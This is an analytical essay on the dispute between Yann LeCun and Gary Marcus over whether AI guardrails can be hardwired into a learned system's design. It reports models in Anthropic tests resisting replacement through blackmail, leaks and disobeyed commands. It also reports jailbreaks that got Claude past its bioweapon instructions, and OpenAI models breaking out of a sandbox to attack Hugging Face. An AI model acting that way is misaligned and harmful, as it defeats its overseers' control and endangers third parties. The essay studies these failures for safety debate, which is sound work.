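# Gary Marcus's objection to Yann LeCun's claim that AI guardrails can be hardwired

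## LeCun's proposal for built-in guardrails

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, claims that engineers can make advanced AI safe by building limits into its design. Under his plan, a system could act only to meet the objectives people give it, and only within guardrails that neither training nor a user can alter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, holds that today's systems break plain instructions and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Both men think the language models behind current chatbots are a poor basis for safe AI. They disagree about whether engineers already know how to build LeCun's alternative or only hope they can.

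LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. Of the three, only he does not fear the technology. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents of AI agents running out of control were "totally preventable". Marcus has written about neural networks since his 1992 monograph on how children acquire language. In an interview with Hoffmann, he added technical criticisms to those in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* and his testimony to the US Senate. The two have argued directly on LinkedIn, where LeCun asked which of Marcus's ideas he was supposed to have come to accept, as Marcus recounts in *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*. Marcus made his complaint about broken instructions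 separately, in his newsletter, and it concerned language models in general.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Its makers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. A chatbot composes an answer by repeating that prediction. An LLM is therefore a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. To get it to refuse a request, such as one for help with a poison, its makers use fine-tuning, which is further training that shifts a model's behaviour. In a common form of fine-tuning, people rate sample answers and the training makes the well-rated kind more likely. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its makers trained or told it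 not to do, for instance by placing the forbidden request inside a story.

LeCun wants guardrails that no input can alter. In this dispute, "hardwired" means that designers build the guardrails into a system's architecture, the fixed plan of its parts and their connections, so that neither training nor the user can change them.

### How the system chooses an action

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes the architecture that LeCun now calls objective-driven AI. It is a position paper about how to combine ideas, almost all of them from earlier work, and does not report a finished system. In the design, a perception module uses signals from cameras and other sensors to estimate the current state of the world. An actor proposes actions, and a world model predicts the state that would follow a given action. A cost module gives each state a single number, which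 is higher for worse states. LeCun calls this number the state's energy and compares it to discomfort. The design also includes a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

The system plans in a loop. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the resulting sequence of states. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor then changes the actions to lower the total, and the loop repeats until the system settles on a plan with a low total. Because every module is differentiable (a small change in its input produces a calculable change in its output), the system can calculate how a slight adjustment to each action would change the total. When actions are discrete choices, as in a board game, it can search through the options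 instead.

The system sends only the first action, or the first few, of the winning plan to the motors. It then observes the world again and makes a new plan, so that it does not act for long on an outdated forecast. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. Their models of the machine are usually equations written by hand, whereas LeCun's world model has to learn from observation. He described designing and training world models as arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades.

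The cost module has a fixed part and a trainable part. Designers write the fixed part, which LeCun calls the intrinsic cost. He insists that it be immune to learning and outside modification, since otherwise the system's behaviour could drift towards something bad. The trainable part, the critic, learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost a situation will lead to later, so the system doesn't have to simulate the distant future each time. Some of the paper's examples of intrinsic cost resemble bodily needs, such as a robot's low battery or an overload on its joints. Others are social, such as finding human pain unpleasant. Another example is a high cost for handling dangerous tools.

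LeCun compares several ways to specify how a machine behaves, including programming a set response to a set condition and defining an objective whose pursuit produces the behaviour. He prefers the objective because a preset response fails when conditions change in a way the programmer did not expect, while a system with an objective can find another way to reach it. In his machine, a rule against hurting people would therefore be a score on predicted situations, and the machine would have to work out which movements keep the score low.

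### The formula, and what is fixed in it

The word "guardrail" has a precise place in LeCun's lecture slides. In the set for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, splits the cost into a task objective, which measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal the user set, and a guardrail objective, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". His diagram applies the task cost to the final predicted state and the guardrail costs to the whole path leading there. Written out, the system looks for the actions a_0, a_1, …, a_{T−1} that minimise

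T(s_T) + Σ G(s_t), where s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).

Here s_t is the system's representation of the state of the world at step t, and a_t is the action it takes at that step. The function f is the world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. G is the guardrail cost of a state, and Σ adds up G over all the predicted states. T is the final step of the plan when it appears as a subscript and the task cost when it appears in front of the bracket. The starting state, s_0, comes from perception.

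Summing G over the path matters because a delivery robot that knocked someone down on the stairs but still arrived at the right door would get a perfect score if only its final state counted. LeCun also wants guardrails at each level of a plan. In his example of a trip from a New York office to Paris, the upper level decides to get to the airport, which becomes the goal for a lower level that handles streets and taxis, and each level has its own guardrail cost. When the world model cannot predict which of several outcomes will follow, the slides allow planning for either the average outcome or the worst one, which is more cautious.

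G is the hardwired term in the formula. The world model f and the perception that supplies s_0 are learned, as is the critic, if the system uses one to estimate costs beyond the end of the plan. A fixed G therefore scores states that learned parts have estimated, and errors in those parts can carry over into its scores.

Two details of the 2022 design further weaken the guardrail. First, the total cost is a weighted sum, and the configurator can change the weights on the intrinsic terms to make the agent concentrate on a particular subgoal. A term that no training can rewrite may therefore still count for more on one task than on another, unless the designers also fix its weight. Second, because planning is slow, LeCun adds a reactive mode, in which a learned policy goes directly from the perceived state to an action without using the world model or the cost. The system trains this policy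 to imitate the planner, whose choices take the guardrail into account, but nothing in the reactive mode checks the action against G before the arm moves.

### A robot with a knife

Suppose a kitchen robot holding a knife has to move its arm across the counter. Swinging fast has a task cost of 1, and moving slowly has a task cost of 4 because of the delay. The guardrail cost, G, is 10 for a fast swing with a person nearby and 0 for slow movement. If a person is certainly present, the fast swing totals 1 + 10 = 11 and the slow movement totals 4 + 0 = 4, so the robot moves slowly. If the kitchen is empty, the fast swing has no guardrail cost, the totals are 1 and 4, and the robot swings fast. Nobody had to program either movement, and the same G would also guide a robot that found a third way to move its arm.

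The guardrail in this formula is a penalty, so a large enough task cost can outweigh it. If the task becomes urgent and moving slowly costs 12 instead of 4, the fast swing, which still totals 11, becomes the lower-cost plan, and the robot swings the knife beside a person even though nothing has malfunctioned. With a constraint, the system would first discard every plan in which G is above zero (or above some small permitted level), then choose the lowest-cost plan among those that remain. However urgent the task, it would not choose the fast swing. Sometimes no plan will remain, so the designers must decide beforehand what the robot does then, presumably stop.

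LeCun describes guardrails as costs to be minimised in his slides and as constraints in later statements. In a reply to Bengio, who has argued that advanced AI should be closer to a predictive model without goals of its own, LeCun wrote that a system should have goals and that "by construction" it "must" achieve them and "must" respect the guardrails; *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the text. Only a constraint, or a penalty so large that no task cost could match it, would ensure that the system respects the guardrails. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for an earlier talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) had written that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". If the search succeeds, minimising a sum guarantees only the lowest total, and whether that total is also safe depends on how the designers set the numbers.

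### The August 2025 post

LeCun made his best-known statement of the claim in August 2025, in response to Hinton. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton had said that companies were wrong to count on keeping AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any control. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported that Hinton proposed giving these systems "maternal instincts" instead. Hinton said that a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and that this works because evolution made the mother care.

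LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his central claim, which is that developers should "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can act only towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". LeCun's top-level guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, and he wanted many simple, low-level ones beneath them. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives his examples of low-level guardrails, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

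LeCun compared these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals. He wrote that evolution hardwired parents to protect their young and sometimes defer to them, and that as a side effect, people and many other animals also look after helpless or cute creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. In an earlier tweet reported by Futurism, he said that evolution had hardwired humans with drives for dominance and submission, and that he saw no reason why people should feel threatened by leading machines smarter than themselves.

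The analogy partly supports LeCun, since it shows that an inborn drive can shape a creature that also learns a great deal, which is the arrangement in his cost module. But instincts act as rewards and penalties that compete with other drives, and parents do sometimes neglect their children. The side effect he mentions, that the drive extends from babies to kittens, is also a problem for him because it shows that evolution specified the drive's target loosely. Hinton and LeCun also agree less than the post suggests. Hinton proposed maternal care because he thought submission would fail, while LeCun includes submission among his guardrails.

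The low-level rules are also much easier to express as a cost function than the high-level ones. For a robot arm near a person, an engineer can at least begin to define G in terms of distances and speeds. Submission and empathy have no such obvious measure. The 2022 paper describes empathy as a response to joy or pain in nearby humans, which requires some way of telling joy from pain.

### Why by design and not by fine-tuning

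In his Harvard slides, LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In the reply to Bengio, he called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. A pure LLM has no step in which it predicts the result of an answer, scores it and looks for a better one. Fine-tuning makes bad answers rarer but does not add that step.

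LeCun also doubts that training can ever cover enough cases. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the cost of having experts write example answers for further training. LeCun argues that there are infinitely many possible questions, so however many common ones the trainers cover, the model may still produce nonsense on a long tail of other prompts. He was talking about wrong answers, but the argument also applies to unsafe ones. A jailbreak can be thought of as a prompt in that tail that someone has deliberately searched for. In objective-driven AI, the guardrail applies to any plan the system considers when it chooses what to do, whether or not training included anything similar.

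LeCun also gives an arithmetical argument in the slides. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a 100-token answer is correct about 37 per cent of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1 per cent. LeCun concluded that the fault was not fixable without a major redesign. The calculation is sound only if errors occur independently and at a constant rate, and if no later token can repair an earlier one. A model that corrects its own mistakes meets neither condition, so this is the weakest of his reasons.

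LeCun's MIT slides sketch a hybrid design for chatbots. The system would first plan an abstract representation of its answer, adjusting it until the task cost and several guardrail costs were low. An LLM would then turn the plan into words. The guardrails would cover things like factual accuracy and toxicity, and LeCun wrote that the design would not need fine-tuning on human ratings. But a module that scores toxicity has to recognise it, and rules for doing so are hard to write by hand. The same slides list learning cost modules among the problems still to solve, as well as planning with inaccurate world models.

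LeCun has also softened his contrast between design and fine-tuning. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that LLMs, too, can be fine-tuned not to give dangerous answers, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Marcus has much less confidence in fine-tuning. He told an audience in December 2025 that "you can't really align" such models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

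## Marcus's argument from jailbreaks and broken instructions

Two of Marcus's newsletter posts about LeCun are relevant to the guardrail claim, though neither mentions guardrails. One, *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* (November 2023), comments on a quarrel among AI researchers on X. Marcus sided with LeCun against Hinton over whether neural networks understand anything, but on regulation and the risks of AI he called LeCun the one "without a plausible argument, just a hope". He did not discuss the architecture LeCun had published the year before.

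The later post followed LeCun's public row with Meta, which Semafor covered on 7 January 2026 in *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang*. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus backed LeCun's decision to leave the company and his interest in world models, but doubted that LeCun's version of them would work.

The objection to hardwired guardrails therefore draws mainly on what Marcus has written about language models in general. In outline it runs:

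1. A safe AI system must reliably obey the constraints its makers set.
2. The leading learned systems break constraints that they can state correctly.
3. Nobody has a method that ends this.
4. LeCun's design also depends on learning, and nobody has shown that it keeps to its constraints.

If all of this holds, nobody yet knows how to hardwire guardrails into a system that learns. Marcus has argued many times for the claims about current systems. The weakest part of the argument is extending them to LeCun's guardrails, which he doesn't do in either post.

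### From chess to Asimov's Laws

In June 2025, Marcus posted *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He argued that if a system cannot reliably learn to follow constraints as simple as the rules of chess, it cannot follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being, or any better set of laws. Marcus said LLMs do not reliably follow such simple rules, so they should not run the military or infrastructure. He suggested pausing their spread into safety-critical work until they follow rules much more reliably.

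Marcus argues from an easy case to a hard one. The rules of chess are few and exact, and anyone who can see the board can check whether a move is legal. "Do not harm people" is much vaguer. But a model can make an illegal chess move for more than one reason. If it plays through text, it has to remember where the pieces are, and it may move a bishop through a pawn because it has lost track of the pawn, even though it has learned how bishops move. Such a model could still reliably refuse to help with a poison, because refusing doesn't require remembering a board. The same distinction matters for LeCun's machine, which could apply a correct rule to a mistaken record of the board and still make an illegal move.

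Some LessWrong readers replied that humans break rules too. One pointed out that organisations still rely on people, and get the reliability they need from procedures in which many people check one another's work. AI systems could work in the same way, and choosing between them and people would then depend partly on which made fewer mistakes. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* had answered a version of this argument the same month. People invented computers to do large, tedious calculations reliably, he wrote, so human error is no excuse for a machine that fails at them.

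The reply weakens any demand for perfect obedience, but it is less convincing about jailbreaks. Cross-checking works best when the checkers make different mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of getting past the model, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000). Another commenter, who was more optimistic than Marcus about getting AI to follow instructions, worried about a stage he called the "alignment uncanny valley", in which failures would be rare enough to tempt people into trusting models with sensitive work, but nobody would be able to push the failure rate as close to zero as they liked.

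Other readers objected that obedience is not enough. One was more concerned about a system that can follow rules but has no motive to follow human moral rules. Another wrote that nobody knows how to write rules that capture what people want well enough that any mind, natural or artificial, would be safe if it followed them. Marcus can accept both points, since his argument depends only on obedience being necessary for safety, not sufficient. They are a bigger problem for LeCun, whose plan depends on somebody writing the right guardrails.

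### Models that know the rule and break it

Marcus took his chess evidence from the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, whose data showed that even o3, then one of OpenAI's reasoning models, struggled with the rules of the game. (A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.) Marcus stressed that such models could explain the same rules. If they couldn't, the illegal moves might only have shown that the models had never learned chess.

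Researchers at Apple tested a simpler procedure, the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of discs of different sizes from the leftmost of three pegs to the rightmost, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven discs and 255 for eight. According to Marcus, Anthropic's Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80 per cent of the time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never, and OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. The researchers also gave the models the algorithm, so that they only had to carry out its steps, but Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told Marcus that this did not help.

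Occasional slips would not explain such a steep drop. An eight-disc solution is about twice as long as a seven-disc one, so a model that erred at random at a constant rate and solved seven discs 80 per cent of the time should have solved eight about 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The tested model solved almost none, which suggests that it stopped carrying out the procedure beyond a certain length. A limit on the length of its answers could produce the same drop, though Marcus denied that this was the cause. He took the result as a warning that users who see a model pass an easy test with four discs may think it has a general solution.

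Some readers of his essay reported better results. One got a correct eight-disc solution from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another said a model had solved nine discs, though only at off-peak times. Single successes do not refute a measured success rate, but they are a reason not to treat eight discs as a limit on all LLMs. The companies have since replaced the models in these tests, so the chess and Hanoi results from 2025 cannot show how well the models of late 2026 follow rules.

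Neither puzzle rewards breaking the rules, but Anthropic's 2025 tests of what it calls agentic misalignment gave models a reason to do so. In these tests, a model could avoid replacement or achieve its goal only by doing something harmful. Marcus (2025), in *LLMs*, quotes the company's finding that models from all the developers resorted to such behaviour in at least some cases, including blackmailing officials and leaking sensitive information to competitors, and that they "often disobeyed direct commands". Marcus also cites an Anthropic test suggesting that, in the right circumstances, a model might be prepared to kill a person. He found this especially disturbing because Anthropic's system prompts, the instructions it gives a model before a conversation starts, advise against harming humans.

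These tests show that models can behave this way, but they are a poor guide to how often models would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers had closed off the harmless options. Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen such behaviour in real deployments. Marcus allowed for this when he told the Axios audience that December that LLMs instructed not to harm humans do it anyway, "or at least potentially do anyway". The behaviour resembles that of the kitchen robot that swings its knife once the cost of moving slowly gets too high, but an LLM has no explicit guardrail cost that an engineer could inspect and raise.

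Marcus's evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. In a June 2025 essay, he reports that Anthropic used its system prompt to instruct Claude not to help users build biological weapons, but that people could easily coax it into doing so. He concluded that Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions, and it can't keep to them", and that the problem was not getting better. Individual cases can show that a safeguard can fail, but he would need success rates for the same attacks on older and newer models to show that safeguards are not improving.

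### Why Marcus thinks nobody has a fix

Marcus's explanation for these failures predates LLMs. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to output whatever number they received, the function f(x) = x. He trained them only on even numbers, written in binary. They could handle some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so none of the training examples ended in 1. The examples fitted the rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" equally well.

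Marcus concluded that neural networks approximate a function near their training examples without learning the abstract rule behind it. He thinks LLMs have the same weakness on a larger scale. A model trained on real-world data will tend to perpetuate the stereotypes in that data even when told not to discriminate by race, age or sex, because the instruction is an abstract principle and the model has learned from examples. On this account, a jailbreak works because the request is too unlike the ones the model learned to refuse.

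This is a plausible explanation of why rules learned from examples are fragile, and it is consistent with LeCun's own complaint about the long tail of prompts that training never covers. It does not show that the weakness is permanent. A LessWrong commenter asked Marcus to write "present LLMs" where he had written "LLMs", since the word can mean either today's best models or the entire class. The commenter would have been very interested if Marcus had evidence and reasoning for the stronger claim that LLMs without outside tools will never reliably follow rules as complicated as those of chess. Results from small networks in 1998 and a 2025 model's score on a puzzle cannot settle whether that claim is true.

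Marcus now cites the AI companies themselves to support his claim that nobody has a fix today. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published in September, Marcus (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marcus adds that the industry, by its own admission, has no real way to make LLMs more reliable. But Hubinger's statement is about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, and a company without a plan for those may still have methods that make its present models more obedient. The statement supports the premise that nobody can end the breaches, but not the stronger claim that nobody can reduce them.

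Many others agree with Marcus on that narrower premise. Fortune (2023) reported LeCun's view that any guardrails put around LLMs may be easy for people to overcome, so LeCun denies that LLMs' failures count against his own design. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, Goertzel calls a model that nobody can jailbreak an unattainable ideal and asks how developers can best get close to it. He would combine LLMs with logical reasoning under uncertainty and with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

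In his September essay, Marcus proposes making determinism "the central mission" if nobody can make LLMs reliable. He writes that classical, deterministic AI follows instructions, and that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website on its own. But determinism only means that the same input always gives the same output. An engineer can in principle make an LLM deterministic by always choosing its most probable next word, but a model that broke a rule would then break it every time it received the same input. A route planner doesn't hack websites because its programmers built it only to return routes. The useful property of classical programs is that an engineer can read the rules in the code and limit what the program can do.

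In October 2026, after a *New York Times* report on incidents involving Anthropic's agents, Marcus went further in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026). He compared the current agents to cars with defective brakes and wanted them off the market until their makers had fixed them. LeCun, by contrast, had told Forlini that the agents in that year's incidents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and that the fault lay in "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain an agent while it works.

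Marcus's post gives LeCun some support. It quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, saying that in one case Anthropic had reported accidentally misconfiguring its safeguards. That failure was in the safeguards around the model, so it doesn't show whether the model would have followed its instructions without them. But the case is also compatible with Marcus's argument, since developers need a strong sandbox partly because they cannot count on the agent to stay within its limits without one.

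### From language models to LeCun's design

Marcus agrees with LeCun that AI needs world models, but he means something different by the term. He thinks a world model must contain explicit, structured knowledge of things like time, space, causality, people and objects, which the system can retrieve directly and reason with. In LeCun's approach, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network learns to predict an abstract representation of a missing or future part of its input. Marcus dismissed JEPA as "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network" and did not expect it to solve many of the problems of LLMs. He added that a fairly large team at Meta had worked on it for several years without much to show.

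Marcus also endorsed a LinkedIn post by a writer he calls Denis O., who argued that JEPA has no physics, no causal map, and no way to recover once its sensory input drifts outside its training data. This is the same problem as the odd numbers, and it is the strongest link between Marcus's work and LeCun's guardrails. A fixed rule against swinging a knife near people gives little protection if the world model fails to predict that someone is about to step forward.

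Much of the evidence about LLMs does not apply to LeCun's planner, because an LLM that ignores its system prompt lacks the separate scoring step that the planner would have. The evidence does support the narrower point that learned parts can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Marcus's examples do not show how much protection a fixed rule can give in those conditions, because they do not test systems that have one.

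The fixed part of the design has also drawn criticism. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post about the 2022 paper, accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but argues that this would require solving a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost, the module that LeCun wants to protect from learning. If that is right, better world models alone would not answer the objection.

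LeCun has come close to granting Marcus's conclusion. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he repeated his claim about hardwired guardrails, but he also described AI safety as a complicated engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet. If so, LeCun may have a principle for building safe machines, but he doesn't yet have a working method.

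Marcus's preferred remedy is unfinished too. In his June 2025 essay, he gave society four choices: keep hoping that more data and richer prompts will make LLMs wise and honest, shut LLMs down until someone solves their problems, hold companies accountable for major harms, or look for architectures that "can actually obey our instructions". He put his hopes in the last but complained that few people wanted to fund it. In the interview with Hoffmann, he proposed integrating neural networks with classical AI and cited AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a successful hybrid. But AlphaFold does not have to obey open-ended instructions from strangers, and Marcus said such integration might only get the field "part of the way there".

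## LeCun's replies

LeCun has answered most of Marcus's argument, but usually in reply to other people who made it. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls that he and LeCun were once friends and did several public events together, and that LeCun posted a photograph of them on Facebook, describing Marcus as his favourite critic. Their later exchange on LinkedIn was about whether LeCun had come to accept Marcus's ideas, not about guardrails.

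In 2017, Marcus and LeCun held a debate at New York University, moderated by the philosopher David Chalmers. They debated whether AI needs more innate machinery, meaning structure that designers build in before any learning starts. Marcus argued that it does, and LeCun wanted as little as possible. LeCun's hardwired guardrails are innate machinery, but he hardwires only the costs and leaves the system to learn what a person is and how people move. Marcus wants some of that knowledge built in too. This disagreement matters because the guardrails depend on what the system has learned about people. LeCun's 2017 position that machines can learn such things from data is probably the closest he has come to answering Marcus directly.

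### LLM failures as an argument for a new design

LeCun concedes that users can get round LLMs' safeguards. He said so to Fortune in 2023 and, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ, again in Seoul in October 2026. He counts these failures in favour of his own design, because an LLM has no explicit objective to which engineers could add a guardrail.

LeCun's reply is a good answer to anyone who concludes from chatbots' failures that no AI can have fixed limits. But it isn't evidence that his own limits would hold, so Marcus could accept it and still ask to see a working system.

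The two kinds of system are also less distinct than they were. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun was careful to say "pure LLM". He acknowledged that in some newer systems a language model produces many candidate answers and a separate neural network rates them and picks the best, which he called a very primitive form of search. Still, designers could make safety part of that rating. If users can jailbreak such a system anyway, the failure is evidence about learned scorers, but not about a hand-written cost function applied to predicted consequences.

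LeCun used the argument in a February 2026 Facebook reply to Bengio. Bengio also thinks current AI is unsafe, but he draws the opposite conclusion about goals because he worries that a capable agent will find it useful to protect itself and gain resources whatever its goal is. His alternative is a predictor he calls Scientist AI, which LeCun rejected on the ground that a system needs goals.

Bengio's proposal answers this by using a predictor without goals as the guardrail for a separate agent. The predictor would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. LeCun's design also has a module that only predicts, but its planner searches for the action with the lowest score, so it can select one that the predictor has wrongly rated as safe. Suppose a hundred plans would all hurt someone, and the world model wrongly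 rates one of them harmless. The planner will tend to choose that one. A separate checker could catch the error if it had learned from different data, but a checker that made the same mistake would let the plan through. Bengio's proposal therefore also depends on learned predictions, and Marcus's doubts about learned systems apply to both designs.

### Turbojets and the missing prototype

LeCun has compared asking how to make human-level AI safe with asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built one yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. He wrote on Twitter that many discussions of AI safety were as speculative as discussions of airliner safety in 1890. He expects AI to develop as other technologies have: developers build a prototype, try it on a small scale, fix its problems and release it more widely, and governments then set safety standards. Digital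 Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared AI's level of risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation keep safe.

This is a reasonable answer to a demand that he produce a finished guardrail now, because much of what makes an engine safe depends on details that nobody can know until the engine exists. But LeCun chose the year 1930, when Frank Whittle had a turbojet design on paper, much as LeCun had a design on paper in 2022. Whittle filed his patent that January and first ran an engine in 1937. His design turned out to work, but in 1930 he could not yet have shown that it was safe.

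With this comparison, LeCun largely concedes Marcus's point about the method. He wrote on Twitter that aligning AI would be manageable and less difficult than many people claimed, but added that "until we have a design for Human-Level AI, it's mere speculation". That qualification applies to his own optimism as much as to other people's fears, and it is consistent with his remark to TIME that nobody has begun to solve the problem. He does not concede that this is a reason for alarm, since he regards an unsolved safety problem as normal at this stage. Marcus regards it as a reason not to rely on the technology yet.

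LeCun usually calls the remaining work engineering, but he told Manyika that building AI at or above human level is "still a scientific question" and needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. Since his guardrails score the predictions of a world model, engineers cannot test them properly until scientists have a world model good enough to plan with.

Repeated engineering also requires failures that people can survive and study. After two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers built later aircraft differently. Hinton and others who fear losing control doubt that a machine much smarter than people would allow a second attempt. LeCun replies, 박 reports from Seoul, that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superpowered system can suddenly appear and rule over humanity. If he is right,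 guardrails will fail first in machines too weak to do irreparable damage.

Marcus's case doesn't depend on a sudden leap, because it concerns products that people already use. The comparison to aviation in 1890 doesn't fit those products. Aviation practice gives some support to his call to recall AI agents, since regulators took a similar step in 2019 when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. In Seoul, LeCun said that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided that developers set proper safety standards. Marcus could accept that statement and still disagree with LeCun about whether any developer has set such standards.

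### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Schneier (2026) describes the set-up in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that he thought was almost certainly GPT-6. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a security vulnerability into a working attack. It had put them in a sandbox without internet access, but had removed the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks.

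LeCun said the agents did as they were told and the sandboxes were badly designed, which puts the blame on the people running the test. He told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which an OpenAI safety researcher had also said that week. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. Speaking in Seoul about recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms, LeCun also blamed flawed sandboxes and companies that deployed agents without enough security expertise, according to JRJ.

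The test conditions partly support LeCun. IBM notes that the researchers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their usual safeguards, which is far from ordinary use. The break-out is therefore weak evidence for Marcus's claim that models disobey rules they can state, and it doesn't show what the same models would have done with their normal safeguards.

But LeCun's phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" is too generous, because OpenAI wanted exploits inside a test, not an attack on another company. If the models attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of their task, they had an objective and followed it by means nobody wanted. That is awkward for LeCun, who says LLMs are unsafe because they have no objectives. He can reply that the agents had a task objective but no guardrail objective, which is the fault he wants to correct. But somebody would still have had to write a guardrail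 that covered breaking into a company uninvolved in the test.

A sandbox is also a fixed limit, which engineers build outside the model and training cannot change. Unlike LeCun's guardrail cost, which is supposed to make the agent prefer plans in which it stays inside, a sandbox has to contain an agent that is trying to get out. Even so, one of the richest AI companies built a fixed limit and, by LeCun's own account, built it horribly. Engineers would also write the guardrail terms, and they could make the same kind of mistakes.

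Developers want more than one barrier so that one can hold when another fails. Suppose a model's trained restraint and its sandbox each fail in one risky situation out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one situation out of 10,000. Without the restraint, the sandbox alone fails in one out of 100. The failures may not be independent, because a more capable model can be better at getting round both. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that models "are getting very good at finding all the cracks". Financial News' *Even if security walls are raised* (2026), which cites reporting by Axios, carried a warning that stronger barriers around tests are no longer enough, because agents keep getting better at solving problems. OpenAI could probably have prevented the July break-out with a better sandbox, as LeCun says, but the same sandbox might not hold next year's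 models.

Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, also faulted OpenAI, but for a different mistake. Alabi thinks the company relied on a fixed assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test with little context (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). A long task can create new risks as the model acquires new capabilities. Alabi wants each such change to prompt a fresh look at what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. LeCun's planner would have a natural place for such a check, since it makes a new plan after every few actions.

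According to IBM, Anthropic said that its latest model stopped pursuing its target once it recognised that it had reached the real internet. If so, the model's own restraint worked after containment had failed, which fits neither man's account very well. Marcus gives such restraint little credit, and LeCun left it out when he blamed the sandboxes. But one company's report about one model cannot show how often such restraint would work.

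### Fine-tuning, as LeCun described it in Seoul

LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. JRJ reports that the same day he also said fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a model's behaviour completely. Together, the two remarks are less of a retreat from "by design, not by fine-tuning" than the first sounds on its own. They are consistent if he meant that fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer without ruling them out, which is what he had said all along.

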